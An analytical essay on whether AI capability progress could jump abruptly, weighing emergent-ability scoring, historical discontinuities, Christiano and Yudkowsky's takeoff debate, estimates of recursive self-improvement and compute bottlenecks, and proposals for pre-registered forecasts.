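Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) responds that the abruptness mostly comes from how performance is scored.

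A sum whose answer has ten digits illustrates the argument made by Schaeffer and colleagues. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. Scores stay near zero and then climb steeply if the test accepts only perfect answers, but they rise gradually if it gives credit for each digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored such tasks with partial credit, most of the abruptness disappeared.

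This convincingly explains what happens inside the models, but it is less reassuring to people affected by the results, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A customer rejects a freelance project that is 80% right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For such tasks, the steep curve is the one that matters, and the smooth one is useful mainly as a warning. Researchers can use it that way only if they know in advance which partial score to watch, and that score is much easier to find after the ability has appeared.

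### Jumps measured in years and months

AI Impacts included two AI trends in its study of sudden progress. The rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't make a jump that large in image recognition either. The best error rate in the image recognition contest was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet set it. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet's gain would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so the jump was about three years, or about four on a logarithmic scale.

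The chess result is fairly solid because it rests on 34 years of ratings, but the AlexNet result rests on a trend drawn through two points. If the error rate had been falling by 0.8 points a year instead of 2.4, AlexNet's gain would have counted as a ten-year jump. AlexNet did not owe its lead to record computing power, since Epoch AI's table shows that another vision system published two months earlier had used more.

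Training compute has no large jumps in that table. Compared with growth of 4.4-fold a year, no record from 2011 to mid-2022 arrived much more than a year early. The largest jump was Google's FLAN model of September 2021, which used 5.4 times the compute of the record set the month before and was about 13 months ahead of that pace. Two systems that played the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, once looked like exceptions, and Epoch AI left them out of an earlier analysis because they distorted the whole trend. The newer table lists both with less compute than an earlier AlphaGo version, so the apparent break was probably an error in the estimates.

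The most useful series for capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing set of benchmarks. Epoch AI set its arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's earlier record. At that rate, five points is a little over four months of progress. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, so subtracting the time between the two models leaves a lead of at most three months. A ten-year jump would have required a lead of 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

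*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the distances on an index of general capability come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ scores, where the step from 115 to 130 need not equal the step from 85 to 100. Measuring jumps in years removes part of the problem, because doubling every score or adding 50 to it would leave the jumps unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale would still change them. Ho and colleagues found that their capability measure predicts METR's time horizons well (R² of 0.85), but each added unit multiplies the horizon about 40-fold, so steady progress on their measure is exponential growth in time horizons. The index is therefore better at showing that one record was unusually early than at showing how much more a model can do.

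The ten-year threshold suits bridges and ships, whose records may stand for decades. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a ten-year jump requires a model with about ten million times the compute of the previous record holder, so finding no such jumps is very weak evidence about whether progress could surprise people.

A better yardstick is the time others need to respond, which in AI is sometimes measured in months. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at the usual pace. The best models with freely downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. A six-month advance would therefore put one company clearly ahead of all its rivals. If a freely downloadable model made the same leap, defenders who count on the usual delay before an ability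 spreads would lose most of their warning. Computing power takes longer to match, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

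## What the computing precedent says about sudden AI progress

The argument from computing to AI is that AI should improve smoothly and across many tasks together, because its progress depends heavily on computing power, an input that many fields share. The last such input, the shrinking transistor, drove improvement on many measures for half a century, and in that time no broad measure of chip technology jumped ten years ahead of its trend.

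A shared input makes measures of progress move together, but it doesn't make the input improve evenly. Transistors improved evenly because each process generation averaged many small advances, new devices took over only once they were slightly ahead, suppliers worked to a common schedule, research effort grew slowly, and production took years to build up. Most arguments for sudden AI progress amount to claims that AI lacks one of these conditions.

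### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, set out the best-known case for gradual progress. He argued that a poor version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually arrives earlier. A somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect, so the world should change a great deal before the most powerful systems exist.

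Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate suggests, giving a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

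*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' 2018 review of arguments about artificial general intelligence, argues that being able to make thousands of copies of an advanced AI system cheaply is not in itself a reason to expect a sudden leap in the world's total AI capability. All software is cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was slightly worse, so the total improves by about as much as each copy does.

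Spending can also smooth progress. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who knew this would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but what a buyer gets per dollar would hardly change. AI Impacts cites nuclear weapons as partial support, since they were a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. It concluded that no argument it had seen raised the chance of a large AI jump above the very low base rate for technology in general, though it called the question open.

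Events since then fit Christiano's account reasonably well. Customers have paid for each generation of imperfect AI models, and the leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. This shows that weaker versions are valuable, but it doesn't show that every later step will have a weaker version just before it.

### When computers do the research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that progress should speed up beyond the Moore's law trend once improving computers do the research. Engineers' brains didn't get faster when chips did, but if AI systems do the thinking, each improvement speeds up the search for the next one.

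As a rough calculation, suppose chip engineers were programs running on their own chips, and the first doubling of speed took two years, as under Moore's law. The engineers would then think twice as fast. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity falls 6.8% a year, which means each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last. The second doubling would therefore take 1.15 years (2 × 1.15 / 2) and the third about eight months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take less than five years.

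Factories and physical experiments would stop such a loop long before that. Still, the calculation shows that the chip record is poor evidence against Yudkowsky. Chip research did get harder, but slowly enough that faster thinkers could have kept ahead. People did the thinking, and their number took more than forty years to grow 18-fold, so progress never accelerated.

AI may lack the slow growth in research effort that helped keep progress in computing smooth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, but no chip company could have expanded its engineering staff nearly that fast.

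AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely fast or long-lasting enough to dominate. That base rate is a fair starting point, but AI Impacts acknowledges in its review that quantitative models of the loop could change its verdict, and economists have since tried to build some.

Christiano instead replies that an AI mediocre at improving AI will come before an excellent one, so the speed-up should itself be gradual. Yudkowsky answers that a tiny difference in design can produce a huge difference in outcome, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times it keeps growing and reaches about 22,000 times its original size after 10,000 generations. Even the growing reaction takes about 700 generations to double, though, so how sudden it looks depends on how long a generation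 lasts. An AI research cycle takes weeks or months, which would leave some time to notice.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI is to this threshold. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

return to research × research gain per capability point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. It is estimated at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. A model gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, rises by a factor of 2.7, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 / 6.5).

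Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the models had gained 16 points since then, so the estimate works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR, the gain would be only 2% to 4% per point.

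The loop is thus probably too weak today, but an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come in the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing.

If the loop did cross the threshold, the first sign would be a change of slope, since each step would come only a little sooner than the last. The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement in it could more than double overall efficiency.

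### Better software without new factories

A better algorithm runs on existing chips as soon as someone writes it, so software progress isn't tied to the shared schedule that discouraged chip makers from getting far ahead.

A single idea in software can also bring a large speedup. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the direct method takes roughly n² steps for n data points. A faster method published in 1965 takes roughly n × log₂ n. For 1,000 points, that cuts the number of steps by a factor of 100, equal to about 13 years of Moore's law. For a million points, the factor is 50,000, or about 31 years.

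Algorithms have improved at very different rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of several decades of progress on large problems. Close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled in less than a year on average.

Progress in training language models looks steadier, probably because developers combine many ideas. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Averaging across many ideas may thus smooth progress in AI software as a whole, even though any one algorithm can still improve suddenly. However, the evidence is thin, and estimates of the current rate of improvement for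 the largest models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year.

Forethought's case for a software-driven explosion does not require a leap. It starts from AI that can do every task in AI research. The computing power used to train such a system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, or millions within a few years. Better software would let the same chips run even more copies.

In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Efficiency would then become infinite after eight months in this model, so some physical limit would have to intervene first.

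The outcome depends on r, the number of times software doubles when all the research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the pace is constant. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer, though if the first took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. At r = 3 the first four doublings would take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

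Forethought relies on Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, which has a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of this evidence comes from periods when people did the research, and it may not apply once thinking becomes abundant but chips do not.

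The main objection to Forethought's case is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Suppose research effort is the harmonic mean of thinking and experiments, and both start at 1. If experiments stay at 1, ten times as much thinking raises research effort to about 1.8, and unlimited thinking raises it only to 2. But if careful thinking can make up for limited experiments, for example by choosing better ones, there is no such ceiling.

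Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing got much cheaper relative to salaries, and estimated how strongly the companies responded by using more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, thinking can replace computing power, and if it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually caps research. Their estimate was 2.58.

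Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments fell to about zero, which means it cannot replace them at all. They do not claim to know which version is right.

Their data can't settle it either. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but with estimates this far apart, nobody can be confident that it did.

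In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that earlier models implausibly let enough first-year students replace a star researcher. To avoid this, the paper separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks. Tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, while the same chips must be spread over more tasks if only capability does. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

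| Estimate | Central value | Needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software returns in image recognition (Epoch AI, used by Forethought) | 1.4 | above 1 |
| Returns to capability (Tadepalli) | 3.45 | above 1 |
| Returns to efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | above 1 |
| Research gain per capability point (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% at most | 15% |
| Substitution of thinking for computing power (Whitfill and Wu) | 2.58 or about 0 | above 1 |

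An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never occurs when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and it occurs 85% of the time when progress is in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so 49% is too high if Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is closer to the truth. The result does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because they ask whether the loop sustains itself today, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued.

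Hardware may also limit software more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the largest models improved about 2.5-fold a year, while those for small models improved only 1.5-fold. New algorithms, then, often help only with more computing power. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until someone built bigger computers, and AI would again improve only as fast as factories could supply chips. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have such computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

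### Computing capacity that is already there

Chips made with a new manufacturing process reached customers slowly because production took time to build up, but a new program can reach every suitable computer within days. If the hardware for very capable AI exists before the software does, one late insight could let all of that hardware run such AI without a similar delay.

However, spare hardware usually enlarges a jump in progress rather than causing it. Suppose a company's chips run a million copies of a program. A new version that does 10% more work per copy raises total output by only 10%, because it replaces a version nearly as good. A new version that needs a tenth of the computing power raises output tenfold, but that jump comes from the software and would also appear on a single machine.

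The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so even a tenfold leap equals only two and a half years of growth. Ten years of growth at that rate is a gain of about 9,500-fold. The fast Fourier transform reduces computation by more than that for a million points, but by far less for a thousand.

Existing hardware can cause a jump by itself if something has kept it from being used, such as a minimum standard. If a program must be fully reliable before anyone can use it, the last small improvement brings a large stock of existing chips into use at once. Combining people with machines softens this effect. Drivers already use computers to find their way, for example, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden gain in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

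The other obstacle is a rule or habit. Christiano, despite his general view, thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then change their minds. Ending a long pause on AI research could have a similar effect if chip production had continued during the pause.

Little capacity seems to be idle now, given the shortage of memory and advanced chips in 2026. Companies can still move chips from one use to another, as OpenAI did for internal coding, and they can do this much faster than the total supply can grow. But this takes chips away from paying customers or other research, which limits how many they will move.

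### One change that affects many skills

Averaging steadied chip progress only because the parts varied roughly independently. An AI model's skills probably don't vary independently, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If surprises in any two skills had a correlation of 0.7, the average of ten skills would be almost as unpredictable as a single skill.

A shared driver passes on shocks as well as steady growth. The end of voltage scaling stopped clock rates from rising across the chip industry within a few years. Demand from AI companies raised the prices of two kinds of memory at the same time. The precedent is much better evidence that AI will improve broadly than that it will improve smoothly.

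Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a change is human evolution. The human brain is a fairly small modification of an ape's. Evolution shaped it for making tools and outwitting rivals, yet people have built nuclear reactors with it. One change apparently raised many abilities at once, including some that evolution had never selected for.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to produce engineers, so it had no reason to make chimpanzees one-tenth as good at engineering as humans. He argues that AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they would find and sell the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky accepts that the processes differ but holds that the human example still proves that such designs exist. Both points seem right. The human case shows that a small change can have very broad effects, but it is weak evidence about how often developers looking for partial success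 will fail to find it. Today's language models, which are useful for many tasks and still poor at others, look more like the intermediate versions Christiano expected.

AI Impacts finds some reassurance in how rarely broad measures of progress have jumped. The first roller coaster suddenly raised the joy caused by roller coasters from zero to a large amount, but it hardly changed the total amount of fun people had. If a new AI ability were important enough to transform the economy, an older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, would have to jump too. AI Impacts therefore thinks an important ability is unlikely to start out at a high level.

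A broad measure could still detect a sudden acceleration too late. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that matter for most work. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An acceleration could therefore begin in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while most of the economy still looked normal. Progress might then spread to other fields, or a lack of suitable data might confine it to those two.

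### Choosing the measure in advance

Critics of the gradual view also object that any history looks smooth to someone who picks the measure afterwards and zooms in far enough. For example, the first nuclear reactor was very nearly able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so in 1942. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, largely from known techniques, so a chart of techniques would look gradual. But Yudkowsky regards its playing strength as a clear break in the trend. He thinks the AI that matters most could similarly be a prototype with no profitable forerunner.

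On this view, AI lacks the orderly succession of devices that computing had. Christiano answers that AlphaGo was a jump because a large company entered a field where only individuals and small teams had worked before, which sharply increased the effort. He expects such jumps to be much less likely where many companies already spend billions. The distinction is reasonable, and it implies that jumps are most likely in approaches that the big companies neglect.

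Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test. He expects fairly normal economic growth until a sudden catastrophe, so every normal year fits both views. In their 2021 debate, Christiano pressed him to say what his theory ruled out before the catastrophe, and they found few clear disagreements to bet on. Yudkowsky granted that a year of 10% growth in world output, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. That evidence would come very late to be useful as a warning.

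A fair test of whether AI progress is sudden has to fix the measure, its scale, the past trend, the size of a surprise and the deadline before anyone sees the result. For example, someone who expects gradual progress could forecast that through 2028 no model will beat the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by more than seven points beyond the gain expected for the time elapsed. Seven points is six months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Someone who expects sudden leaps would have to name the measure that will depart from its trend and by how much. The forecast should also cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise a company could produce an apparent jump by holding back several generations and then releasing the newest, or hide a real jump by releasing nothing.

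Some existing yardsticks are hard to use this way. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines the length of a takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do 100%. People could argue for years about whether AI had passed the 20% mark. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. That forecast is specific, but it would be easy to dispute whether a system *could* do this if nobody let it try.

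In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, the computing power used for AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. A single early model would not settle the question, because it concerns a change in the growth rate, but both groups gave their estimates before the answer was known.
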